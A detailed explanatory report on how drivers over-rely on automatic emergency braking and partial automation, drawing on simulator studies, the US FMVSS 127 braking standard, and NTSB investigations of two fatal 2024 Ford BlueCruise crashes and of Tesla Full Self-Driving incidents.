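| | Experienced drivers | Novice drivers |
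|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 | 28 |
| Braked when they believed the other car had emergency braking | 57% | 62% |
| Braked when they believed it did not | 55% | 63% |
| Average delay in braking linked to the belief | 0.13 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Extra distance travelled at 60 km/h | 2.2 metres | 2.5 metres |

Drivers were about equally likely to brake in both conditions, but they braked slightly later when they believed the other car could stop itself. Among novices, this delay depended on trust, which Kinosada and colleagues measured by asking participants how much they agreed with statements about emergency braking, such as that it would completely prevent collisions. The delay was 0.31 seconds, or about five metres of travel, for novices whose trust was one standard deviation above average, and practically zero for those one standard deviation below.

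These results partly support Inagaki. Trusting the other car's brakes did not stop drivers from using their own, but it made them wait longer, even though a collision would have involved them too. Only two of the 39 experienced drivers had ever felt emergency braking activate while driving, so a system seems able to affect drivers' behaviour even when they have little experience of it.

The drivers also seemed largely unaware of the change. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two groups rated how much they had deliberately changed their behaviour at 2.2 and 2.3 on average. Inagaki treats over-reliance as a choice in which the driver weighs a benefit against a risk. If the delay happens without such a choice, drivers may not avoid it even when the risk outweighs the benefit.

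The experiment took place in a simulator, so participants were not using emergency braking in their own cars and a crash could not hurt them. The delay estimates are based on only 19 experienced drivers and 15 novices, because the researchers excluded anyone who had not braked at least once in every condition. For the experienced drivers, the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) ran from 0.01 to 0.25 seconds, so the real effect could be tiny. Kinosada and colleagues describe a delay of several hundred milliseconds, which fits the novices with high trust but overstates the averages.

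A more direct test would compare how often drivers look away from the road during months of ordinary driving in cars with and without automatic emergency braking. This would also cover the time before an emergency, which Inagaki's argument leaves out.

### How many crashes does it prevent?

The evidence that automatic emergency braking prevents crashes is much stronger than the evidence that drivers over-rely on it. PARTS found that cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49.1% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead. That figure already accounts for any such crashes caused by drivers who had become less careful.

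It does not include crashes in which the car braked and another vehicle hit it from behind. If those crashes were as severe as the ones the system prevents, unneeded braking would have to cause about one new crash for each one prevented to cancel the benefit. This seems very unlikely, but comparing how often cars with and without the system are struck from behind would be a better test.

Emergency braking can also save lives even when it doesn't prevent the collision. The NTSB describes a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 74 mph. If the car starts braking at 1 g (about 9.8 metres per second squared) 146 feet away, it still hits the vehicle, but at about 39 mph. The NTSB cites an analysis of American crash data in which the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

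### The American standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, they must brake automatically, but the standard does not specify how much the braking must reduce the impact speed. They must also avoid pedestrians at speeds up to about 45 mph, and the requirements apply in the dark. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

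Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard, but the agency left it largely unchanged in November 2024. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, then challenged the standard in court, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. The association's president had predicted that the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Smaller manufacturers would have until September 2032. The existing deadlines stand unless NHTSA issues a final rule, as Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* wrongly presents the extension as settled.

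NHTSA proposed delaying the automatic emergency braking deadline by two years because 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light in early tests. Ford did not expect its own system to recognise a stationary vehicle in these conditions. NHTSA is also concerned that manufacturers might be unable to sell some cars because they could not certify them in time. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Most new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so a delay would mainly postpone improvements in its performance.

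A manufacturer could pass more of the braking tests by lowering the confidence threshold, but the car would then brake for more signs and shadows, so the standard also includes tests for false activation. BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that the standard does not permit deactivation, except in very limited law enforcement circumstances. This would keep the protection in place for drivers who now switch it off in irritation, but someone whose car brakes for the same overpass every morning would have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. It is therefore important that the false activation tests represent real roads well.

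## Why drivers stop supervising partial automation

Drivers see partial automation succeed on almost every mile, whereas they rarely see emergency braking work. This success makes partial automation pleasant to use and hard to supervise.

Before an accident, the system has often handled ordinary traffic well for many miles. The driver expects it to keep doing so, and their attention shifts to a phone, the scenery or their own thoughts. When the car meets something it cannot handle, the driver has to notice the problem, understand it, decide to take over, and brake or steer. Someone driving manually has to do the same things, but already has their hands and feet in place and has no reason to wait for the car to respond.

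A driver who over-trusts the system can crash even when it works as its designers intended. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that this definition was too narrow, since a driver who believes the system is smarter than it is may stop monitoring the steering.

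### Why a thousand good miles prove little

Suppose a system meets a situation it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles on average. If the risk is the same on every mile, the chance of meeting no such situation is

P(none in m miles) = e^(−m ÷ M)

where m is the distance driven and M is the average distance between these situations. For 1,000 miles this gives e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

| Distance driven | One failure per 2,000 miles | One failure per 10,000 miles | One failure per 100,000 miles |
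|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 61% chance of none | 90% | 99% |
| 5,000 miles | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 10,000 miles | 0.7% | 37% | 90% |

If 1,000 people each drove 1,000 miles with a system that fails on average once in 10,000 miles, about 905 of them would have no trouble. The other 95 or so would meet about 100 dangerous situations between them. A driver whose first 1,000 miles went perfectly has almost no evidence about whether the system fails once in 10,000 miles or once in 100,000, because either system would usually get through 1,000 miles without trouble.

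The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so 1,000 miles without a failure don't change the risk over the next 1,000. Real failures are likely to cluster where markings are worn, the sun is low or traffic has stopped. Suppose the system fails once in 100,000 miles on a driver's commute but once in 1,000 miles on roads with roadworks. The driver will almost certainly have no failures in 1,000 miles of commuting, then face a nearly 10% chance of one in the first 100 miles of roadworks. Clustering can also help drivers, who soon learn to hold the wheel at a bend where the system drifts every morning.

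### Losing vigilance and choosing to look away

Even people who are trying to supervise properly can lose vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention over a long period. The British Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 studies of partial automation and found that drivers generally paid less attention when using it than when driving manually.

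In one of these studies, a simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, drivers had to distinguish safely stopped vehicles from hazardous ones. With partial automation, they became worse at this as the drive went on and increasingly reported hazards that weren't there. In manual driving, these false reports became rarer over time. Another simulator study in the review found that automation had no effect on how alert drivers felt. Drivers may therefore lose vigilance without realising it, although the two studies measured different things.

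Long, monotonous drives seem to make the problem worse. A study on a Swedish motorway found that partial automation increased sleepiness mainly at night, with little or no effect during the day. A Dutch study with ten-minute drives found no difference in how sleepy people felt. Supervising the system for an hour on an empty road at night may therefore be much harder than supervising it during a short daytime demonstration.

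Drivers sometimes stop supervising by choice, as when they pick up a phone, even if poor vigilance later makes the consequences worse. According to the Department for Transport, a study of everyday driving found that experienced users of partial automation were nearly twice as likely to do something else while it was on as when driving manually. Another study linked misuse, such as phone use or driving on unsuitable roads, to nearly 60% of the safety-critical events it examined.

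Automation may not have caused all of the extra distraction in these figures. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and someone who already wants to read a message may switch it on first because that seems safer than reading while steering. In an on-road experiment in the same review, drivers made phone calls as often with automation as without it, and were slightly less inclined to text with it. They may have been more cautious than usual because researchers were studying them.

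### Confusion about what is on, and wrong beliefs about limits

A careful driver can still fail to supervise if they do not know that the car has stopped doing part of the driving. Researchers call this mode confusion. A slight turn of the wheel or a knock against the cruise control stalk can switch a function off, and the change on the dashboard may be easy to miss. In an Australian study described by the Department for Transport, drivers sometimes thought the car was still in automated mode after it had returned to manual control. In a survey of 838 Volvo drivers, many struggled to distinguish a system that was available but off from one that was on but not intervening.

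Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph with 0.9 metres between each side and the lane markings. Its steering assistance switches off just as the road enters a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, but its cruise control stays on. If the car continues straight, it reaches the edge of its lane in about 1.4 seconds. A driver who believes the car is steering could easily spend that long wondering why it is drifting. Because the speed stays steady, the driver may think everything is still working.

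Other drivers know that the system is on but are wrong about what it can do. The Department for Transport cites a survey in which only 9% of more than 700 people knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. In other surveys, drivers wrongly believed that adaptive cruise control could respond to traffic lights. Owning a car with partial automation did not reliably improve people's knowledge of the system's limits. Drivers who rated their own understanding highly often did badly when researchers tested them.

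Drivers who confuse the system's modes need a different remedy from drivers who misjudge its limits. A clearer dashboard could show a driver that automated steering is off, but a driver who knows it is on may still wrongly expect it to handle a sharp bend in heavy rain.

### What 103 Tesla users reported

People using the same system may misuse it deliberately or because they misunderstand it. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, two Tesla systems that drivers have to supervise. Some users knowingly broke the rules and found it easy to get around the check for hands on the wheel. Others used the systems in unsafe places because they lacked experience or did not understand the systems' limits.

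*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with Full Self-Driving Beta users about why they took over. One driver had not seen an object in the road until their fiancé pointed it out, and said they would have hit it if they had not taken over. Another saw a woman waiting at a crossing and expected the car to turn towards her, which it did when the light changed. The second driver was much better placed to intervene because they were already expecting trouble.

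The interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. They cover one manufacturer's systems, and people who agree to discuss their car with a researcher are probably more interested in the technology than most drivers. Drivers who gave up the system after a bad week may be less likely to take part, and the interviews exclude anyone killed in a crash while using it. Participants also had to recall what they were thinking, which is difficult after a frightening event.

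Mukherjee and colleagues interpret Nordhoff's findings as evidence that over-trust comes from how companies and regulators have set up partial automation, rather than from individual recklessness. Poor information about limits seems to explain some of the misuse, but it cannot easily explain why someone would deliberately defeat a safety check. Interviews without a comparison group also cannot separate the effects of the system's design from those of who chose to use it.

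### Looking at the hazard without expecting to act

Drivers can fail to supervise automation adequately even when their eyes are on the road. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), which reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in total. All of the researchers worked for Volvo Cars. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

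Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into an object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers must not only see the object but also understand that they need to act.

The share of drivers who would fail to react to a stationary car on a public road may differ from 28%. Some drivers might have judged a garbage bag to be harmless, and people on a test track may assume that the researchers would not let them have a serious accident. These doubts apply more to the size of the figure than to the main lesson that a driver can look straight at an obstacle and still wait too long.

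Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) measured that wait more precisely in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. They asked 48 people to drive a simulator through a town at 30 mph, with and without hands-free partial automation. In three of the six events on each drive, a pedestrian or an oncoming car moved into the driver's path, and in the other three it stopped in time. Cameras in the driver's glasses recorded where the driver looked.

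Drivers looked at the three real hazards about equally early in both modes, but they acted later with automation.

| Hazard | First action in manual driving | First action with automation | Extra distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 seconds before the danger became real | 0.39 seconds after | 13 metres |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 seconds after | 0.66 seconds after | 9 metres |
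| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 seconds before | 0.59 seconds before | 14 metres |

Over-trust does not easily explain this delay, because Lee and colleagues had told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. With automation, drivers were also less likely to react to pedestrians who stopped at the kerb. In manual driving, people ease off or steer slightly when someone might step out, which takes almost no effort. With automation, the same precaution means switching the system off, so drivers seem to wait until they are sure the person will step out.

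The instructions may have increased this effect, because participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible. But they encountered an event about once a minute, so they had good reason to stay ready. After an hour without incident, a driver might respond even more slowly.

### How trust spreads beyond what the driver has tested

Victor's drivers had 30 minutes of success before the conflict. Itoh, in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, offers a model of how such experience can lead to a false expectation. It compares how well the system works with how well the driver thinks it works, situation by situation. The system's trustworthiness is

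T(system) = Σ P(success in situation i) × P(situation i)

where the sum covers only the situations that the designers intended the system to handle. The driver's trust has the same form, but uses the driver's own estimates and the driver's own list of situations.

Suppose a cruise control can brake at up to 0.25 g. Half of situations need gentle braking, 30% need moderate braking and 20% need nearly full braking. If the system always succeeds in the first two groups and succeeds nine times in ten in the third, its trustworthiness is 0.5 + 0.3 + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.98. A driver who has never seen it brake harder than 0.2 g, and expects no harder braking, might trust it completely, at 1.0. Itoh would not call this over-trust, although 1.0 is higher than 0.98, because the driver expects only what the system can do.

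Drivers can over-trust a system in three ways. They may overestimate its chance of success in a situation it is meant to handle. They may expect it to work in situations beyond its limits, for example by relying on the cruise control to cope with a 0.35 g stop. Or they may misunderstand its function, for example by expecting the cruise control to brake for a stationary queue when it ignores stationary objects.

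Itoh proposes that trust spreads by a "ripple effect", in which a system's success in easy situations raises the driver's expectations for harder ones. These higher expectations are not sensible, because cruise control does not get better at braking with practice the way a new employee gets better at a job.

A simulator study tested the idea with twelve drivers over four days. Their cruise control could brake at up to 0.25 g. They knew it had a limit but not what the limit was. The car ahead usually slowed at 0.1 or 0.2 g, and occasionally at 0.35 g. At 100 km/h, a car braking at 0.25 g needs about 45 metres more to stop than one braking at 0.35 g, so drivers had to step in when the gap was shorter than that.

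Most drivers braked later and later in the easy trials. Three of them crashed once each in the 84 trials with hard braking. In the final trial, the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary queue, and one of the 12 drivers hit it. That driver told Itoh they had expected the cruise control to slow the car. They had often seen it respond to a car that was stopping, and seem to have assumed it would also respond to one that had already stopped. All four drivers were looking ahead when they crashed, as in Victor's study.

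Drivers who braked later in a 0.2 g trial also tended to brake later in the next 0.35 g trial, with a correlation of 0.54. A ripple effect would produce this pattern, but some people may simply brake late. The comparisons between drivers who crashed and those who didn't are less certain than they appear, because they counted each trial as a separate observation although hundreds of trials came from the same few people. Real cruise controls may also alert the driver at maximum braking, which this one did not do.

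Distrust can also spread from one situation to another. The Department for Transport describes a study in which people who had driven a partially automated car on real roads then trusted it less to handle rain, darkness or a deer, although they had not met all of these on the drive. Seeing the system struggle in one situation may have made them doubt it in others. The effect of bad experiences may not last, however. A crash or near miss in Itoh's simulator made drivers brake earlier for at least the next several trials, but other simulator studies in the review found that trust recovered after a period without errors.

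### How long a takeover takes

When a system detects that it is about to reach a limit, it can alert the driver. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* describes a simulated Level 3 car that gave drivers 45 seconds to resume control near the end of an automated section and eight seconds after an unexpected event, such as the loss of a sensor. At 70 mph the car travels about 1,400 metres in 45 seconds and 250 metres in eight.

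Drivers in a simulator who had five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle could take control in a couple of seconds. Those who had five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots, so drivers need more time to take over well than to touch the controls. On a test track, drivers received a request to take over before the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal roadworks. All of them switched off the automation well before they reached the roadworks, and none crashed.

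This contrasts with Victor's study, even though the situations were very similar. A takeover request alerts the driver to intervene immediately. In a silent failure, the system does not detect the problem and gives no alert, so the driver has to work out from the road or the car's behaviour that they need to intervene, and when. Response times from experiments with takeover requests therefore cannot show how quickly drivers would respond to silent failures.

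Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph when the vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal a stationary car 120 metres away. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 61 metres, which leaves the driver about 1.9 seconds to notice the car, understand that it is stationary, decide to act and reach the brake. A driver who does all this in 1.5 seconds stops in time. If they take a second longer, a delay similar to the longest that Lee and colleagues measured, they hit the stationary car at about 39 mph.

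Drivers can anticipate some automation failures. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to identify situations the automation could not handle. Before these predictable failures, they changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did with unpredictable ones. The sample was small, and the training took place shortly before the test, so a driver who last read the manual two years ago may not recognise the same situations.

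Laboratory conditions can also make drivers unusually ready to take over. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, participants practised taking over, then supervised a series of 15-second drives with their hands resting on the wheel. Researchers can use this setup to study steering, but they can learn little from it about drivers who have had nothing to do for an hour.

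It is unclear how much keeping hands on the wheel helps. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found no such benefit in a test-track conflict like Victor's. This may be because holding the wheel lets drivers feel and correct a steering error, but does not tell them that the car will fail to brake.

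### Does more trust mean less attention?

Pipkorn and colleagues also found that only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. This supports the view that trust delays action, but the finding may not be independent of Victor's. Both studies report on 76 drivers and share an author, so they may describe the same people. Several studies in the Department for Transport's review also link high trust to less attention to the road.

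Other evidence in the review complicates the link. Tesla owners in one American study kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on. Some road studies that recorded brain activity found drivers as engaged with partial automation as in manual driving, though these drivers had never used it before and may have been alert because it was new. A Chinese survey found that trust rose with longer use, but the increase in respondents' stated willingness to do other things while driving was not statistically significant.

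Part of the problem is how researchers measure trust. A driver who rates their trust in the system at four out of five might mean that it works well on motorways or that it would stop for a child at night, and these beliefs have very different consequences. A questionnaire at the end of a drive also misses changes in trust from one minute to the next.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tried to follow such changes in 16 people in a driving simulator. The input to their model is the complexity of the road, which is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The model uses this to update the driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload every second. The equation for trust is

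T(next second) = a × T(now) + b × complexity + c

where a determines how slowly trust changes, b is the effect of a construction zone and c allows for a steady drift. Risk and workload have equations of the same form. The output is whether the automation is on or off. The model predicts that it will be on if trust is above the driver's personal threshold, perceived risk is below another threshold, or workload is above a third.

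For example, suppose that a is 0.98, b is −0.006 and c is 0.014. Trust settles at 0.7 on an ordinary road and falls towards 0.4 in a construction zone. If the driver's threshold is 0.5 and neither of the other conditions applies, the model predicts that the driver will switch off the automation after about 55 seconds in the zone.

Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to each of the 16 participants. Changes in trust alone accounted for switching the automation on or off in six people, and changes in perceived risk alone did so in three. Two people responded to both, and one to trust and workload. For the other four, no threshold explained any switching. The fitted models gave the correct state of the automation, on or off, more than 80% of the time for 13 participants. When the researchers fitted seven of the better models to the first half of the drive and tested them on the second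 half, only four did as well.

For some drivers, how dangerous the road ahead seems appears to matter more than how much they trust the system. They might leave the automation on in light traffic even if they don't trust it much. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' point that people also rely on a system to save effort.

The experiment used a Level 3 system that never failed. In the model, "reliance" means only that the automation is on, whether the driver is watching the road closely or asleep. To test whether trust leads to inattention, researchers would need to track trust and gaze together over months of ordinary driving.

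## What crash investigations show about partial automation

Researchers can measure where drivers look and how much they trust the car in a simulator, where there is no real danger. After a real crash, investigators have to work out what the driver was doing from whatever the car recorded. Two fatal crashes in early 2024 left better records than most. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise switched on hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, steers and controls speed on motorways that Ford has approved, while a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking.

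### San Antonio: a stopped car in view for 12 seconds

At 9.48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following navigation directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stationary in his lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, and the car hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, killing the Honda's driver.

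The road was straight, dry and lit, with little traffic. According to the NTSB, the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would have needed about 775 feet to stop.

However, a distant car at night does not obviously look stationary. The main clue is that it appears to grow as the driver gets closer, at a rate of roughly

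growth in apparent width = actual width × closing speed ÷ distance²

To a driver approaching at the Ford's speed, a stationary car 1.8 metres wide appears to widen by only 0.02 degrees a second from 400 metres away. From 100 metres, with three seconds left, it appears to widen 16 times as fast. The driver therefore had less than 12 seconds to realise that the Honda was not moving, and a very short glance might not have been enough. But a woman driving a Chevrolet in the same lane noticed in time to change lanes. She was between 5 and 15 seconds ahead of the Ford, by her varying estimates, so her car did not block the Ford driver's view of the Honda right up to the last moment.

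The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He was mostly looking at the navigation on the central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at it for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, with brief glances at the road in between. His last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB report gives his total time looking ahead as at most 0.4 seconds in one place and about one second in another.

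The car had also alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds. He could have seen the Honda during the last 12 seconds, but he was looking away for about the first four of them and at least four of the last five. Even if he watched the road for the three seconds in between, he looked ahead for no more than about four of the 12 seconds.

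The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the legal limit in Texas, and may have been incapacitated.

### Philadelphia: alcohol, a probable phone and 72 mph in roadworks

At 3.16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. Her Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph, and again neither the car nor its driver had braked. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane behind a broken-down Toyota Prius, apparently to help. He and the Prius's driver both died. One was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car.

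The Ford driver told police that she had been drinking. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed. Pennsylvania's legal limit is 0.08. The estimate came from a hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash, which measured 0.126 grams per decilitre in her blood serum. Serum gives a higher reading than whole blood, so the NTSB divided this by 1.2 to get 0.105. It then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 per hour. This assumes that she had absorbed all the alcohol before she crashed. A blood test also found the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the amount did not show whether it was still affecting her.

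The driver camera classed the driver as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds before the crash. But a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel, roughly in line with the road.

The curve of the road gave a clear view of the Elantra for at least 524 feet, which is about five seconds at 71 mph or nearly eight at 45 mph. But a Hyundai Genesis had been ahead of the Ford and may have hidden the stopped vehicles for part of that time before swerving around them. The Ford's main BlueCruise module saved only two seconds of data from before the crash, so the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes.

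Speed matters most if the Genesis did block the view. The Elantra might then have come into sight only two seconds before the crash, when the Ford was about 64 metres away. In that case, a sober, attentive driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 8 metres per second squared would still have hit it at about 62 mph. Travelling at 45 mph, the same driver would have stopped about nine metres short of it. With a clear view of the full 524 feet (160 metres), that driver could have stopped from 45 mph or from the Ford's actual speed.

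### Ford's 20 mph speed tolerance

The Ford had a form of intelligent speed assistance that could adjust the cruise control to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. They could also set it to hold the car at up to 20 mph above the limit.

The NTSB inferred that this system was off in Philadelphia because the car was travelling at 72 mph, and the system allows no more than 20 mph above the speed limit, which temporary signs had set at 45 mph. That inference depends on the camera having read those signs. The car's map still gave the normal limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed up to 75 mph. The NTSB thought the camera should have read the signs, which were clearly visible, and the system gives the camera priority over the map. The NTSB is probably right, but cameras sometimes misread speed limits, and the car recorded neither the limit it had detected nor whether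 the system was on.

Even if the system had been on and had read the signs correctly, it could have let the car travel at 65 mph. At that speed, an attentive driver in the example with two seconds' warning would have hit the Elantra at about 51 mph instead of 62.

Some tolerance is sensible, because drivers may switch off a system that makes them much slower than the traffic around them. But 20 mph above a 45 mph limit is a lot, particularly in roadworks. The NTSB also objected that drivers cannot judge the added risk unless they understand the sensors' limits. Above 65 mph, for example, the cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle. The Philadelphia driver was exceeding that speed, and a driver in San Antonio could do so while obeying the 70 mph limit.

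### Probable causes and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation. It attributed the distraction to over-reliance on BlueCruise. The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane.

The NTSB (2026) attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone, that stemmed from over-reliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. The driver's speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise. The NTSB also criticised driver monitoring and the lack of federal standards for partial automation.

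WardsAuto reports that a Ford spokesperson responded that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and that alcohol impairment was "a key factor in these incidents". The claim about alcohol is fair for Philadelphia but misleading for San Antonio, where police found no signs that the Ford driver was intoxicated, although they did not test his blood. The driver with the very high alcohol level was in the stationary Honda, and his drinking may explain why the car was in the road but not why the Ford driver failed to see it.

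Ford's point about defects is also narrower than it sounds, because the NTSB thought the car's collision avoidance systems probably could not handle either situation.

### What the cars recorded and what investigators inferred

The speeds and the absence of braking come from the cars' own records. The explanations of the drivers' behaviour rest on weaker evidence.

| Inference | Evidence for it | What is missing |
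|---|---|---|
| Navigation distracted the San Antonio driver | Gaze records and his own account | Records for his second phone, which the NTSB could not obtain |
| He over-relied on BlueCruise | Two distraction alerts within 30 seconds, and nearly 12,000 miles on a car he had bought new | An interview with the NTSB, which he declined through his lawyer |
| His car did not recognise the Honda as a hazard | It never requested emergency braking | Detailed sensor data, because the main BlueCruise module saved nothing from the crash |
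| The Philadelphia driver was using her phone | The photograph from the driver camera | The phone itself; records show no call or text at the time |
| Her speed assistance was off | The car was travelling at more than 65 mph | Any record of whether the system was on |

The photograph of the San Antonio driver is also ambiguous, because his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. But he was upright, the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and his repeated glances between the screen and the road suggest that he was awake.

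### What does over-reliance add as an explanation?

People also crash ordinary cars while looking at navigation or driving drunk. Over-reliance can help explain such crashes in partially automated cars only if the automation changed what the drivers did.

The NTSB defines over-reliance as using automation without monitoring it properly, or in situations for which it is not designed. Under this definition, any driver who looks away for too long is over-relying, whatever they believe about the car. Inagaki's definition is stricter because the over-reliance must result from a mistaken belief that the system can cope. The NTSB's evidence shows that the drivers did not monitor the system, but it reveals much less about what they believed.

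The evidence that the driver relied too much on the automation is stronger in the San Antonio crash. At 74.7 mph, a car travels 167 metres in five seconds. If it is pointing half a degree away from the direction of the lane, it moves nearly 1.5 metres sideways in that time, enough to put it over the line. Someone steering manually therefore has to look up often to stay in the lane. BlueCruise removed that reason to look up, which made it much easier for the driver to look away for five seconds twice in half a minute.

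The driver seemed to understand how BlueCruise worked, so he may have known that he was supposed to watch the road. He could still have over-trusted it by assuming that it would slow for a stopped car. Or he might have known that it was fallible and looked at the screen anyway because he needed directions.

Alcohol, speed and a phone could easily explain the Philadelphia crash without over-reliance. The driver may already have been inattentive before she switched on the automation. Data the car sent to Ford show her eyes off the road three times between 113 and 106 seconds before the crash, when BlueCruise was off or on standby, though these may have been short glances, perhaps at the controls she was about to use.

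BlueCruise may still have made things worse by keeping the car in its lane at a steady 71 to 72 mph while she held the phone. It may also have prevented a crash earlier in the journey, since a drunk driver steering manually might have drifted into a barrier. The records cannot show what would have happened without it.

### Two investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Both Fords failed to brake when necessary. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving for failing to warn drivers and for taking the wrong action.

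NHTSA opened the first investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The concern is that the system may not detect when its cameras cannot see well enough, or may not warn the driver in time. If the car keeps steering smoothly through glare without an alert, the driver may assume that its cameras can see more than a person can.

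The second investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns breaches of traffic law. At that point the agency had 58 reports, including some of cars that ran red lights or drove against traffic. Fourteen of the incidents involved crashes or fires, and there were 23 injuries. Opening an investigation does not establish that a car has a defect.

A driver may have very little time to correct an error of this kind. If a car waiting at a red light accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it will travel six metres in about 2.4 seconds, possibly into the path of crossing traffic. A driver with a foot over the brake can stop it, but one who is reading a message might feel the car move and assume that the light has turned green.

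Investigators reported that the driver in the June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, had overridden the system. If so, the crash should not count as a case of a driver waiting for the automation to respond, even if the system had been on shortly beforehand.

### Three fatal crashes reported in November 2026

Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November that three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged had appeared in Tesla's filings with NHTSA. These are probably the three below, which other outlets described using Electrek's analysis of the filings.

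The first happened shortly before 4 a.m. on 31 May 2026, on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida. According to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, a truck had overturned across two lanes, and a 25-year-old man had stopped to help its driver. A Tesla Model 3 hit the truck and the man, killing him and two of the Tesla's passengers. Tesla reported a speed of 71 mph before the crash.

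As in the Philadelphia crash, it was night, the obstacle was stationary, and one of the victims had got out of his car to help. But there is no public record of where the Tesla driver was looking. Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* reports that local authorities initially emphasised poor visibility and the difficulty of seeing an overturned, badly lit truck. So even an attentive driver might have struggled to avoid it.

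Playtech also describes a crash on 12 September in El Dorado Hills, California. A Model Y left the road, hit a tree and caught fire, killing three of the four people inside. Tesla reported a speed of about 74 mph before the crash. In the third crash, on 30 September, a Model X left a road in Naples, hit a traffic light pole and rolled over. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* reports that a passenger died and that police had not determined the cause.

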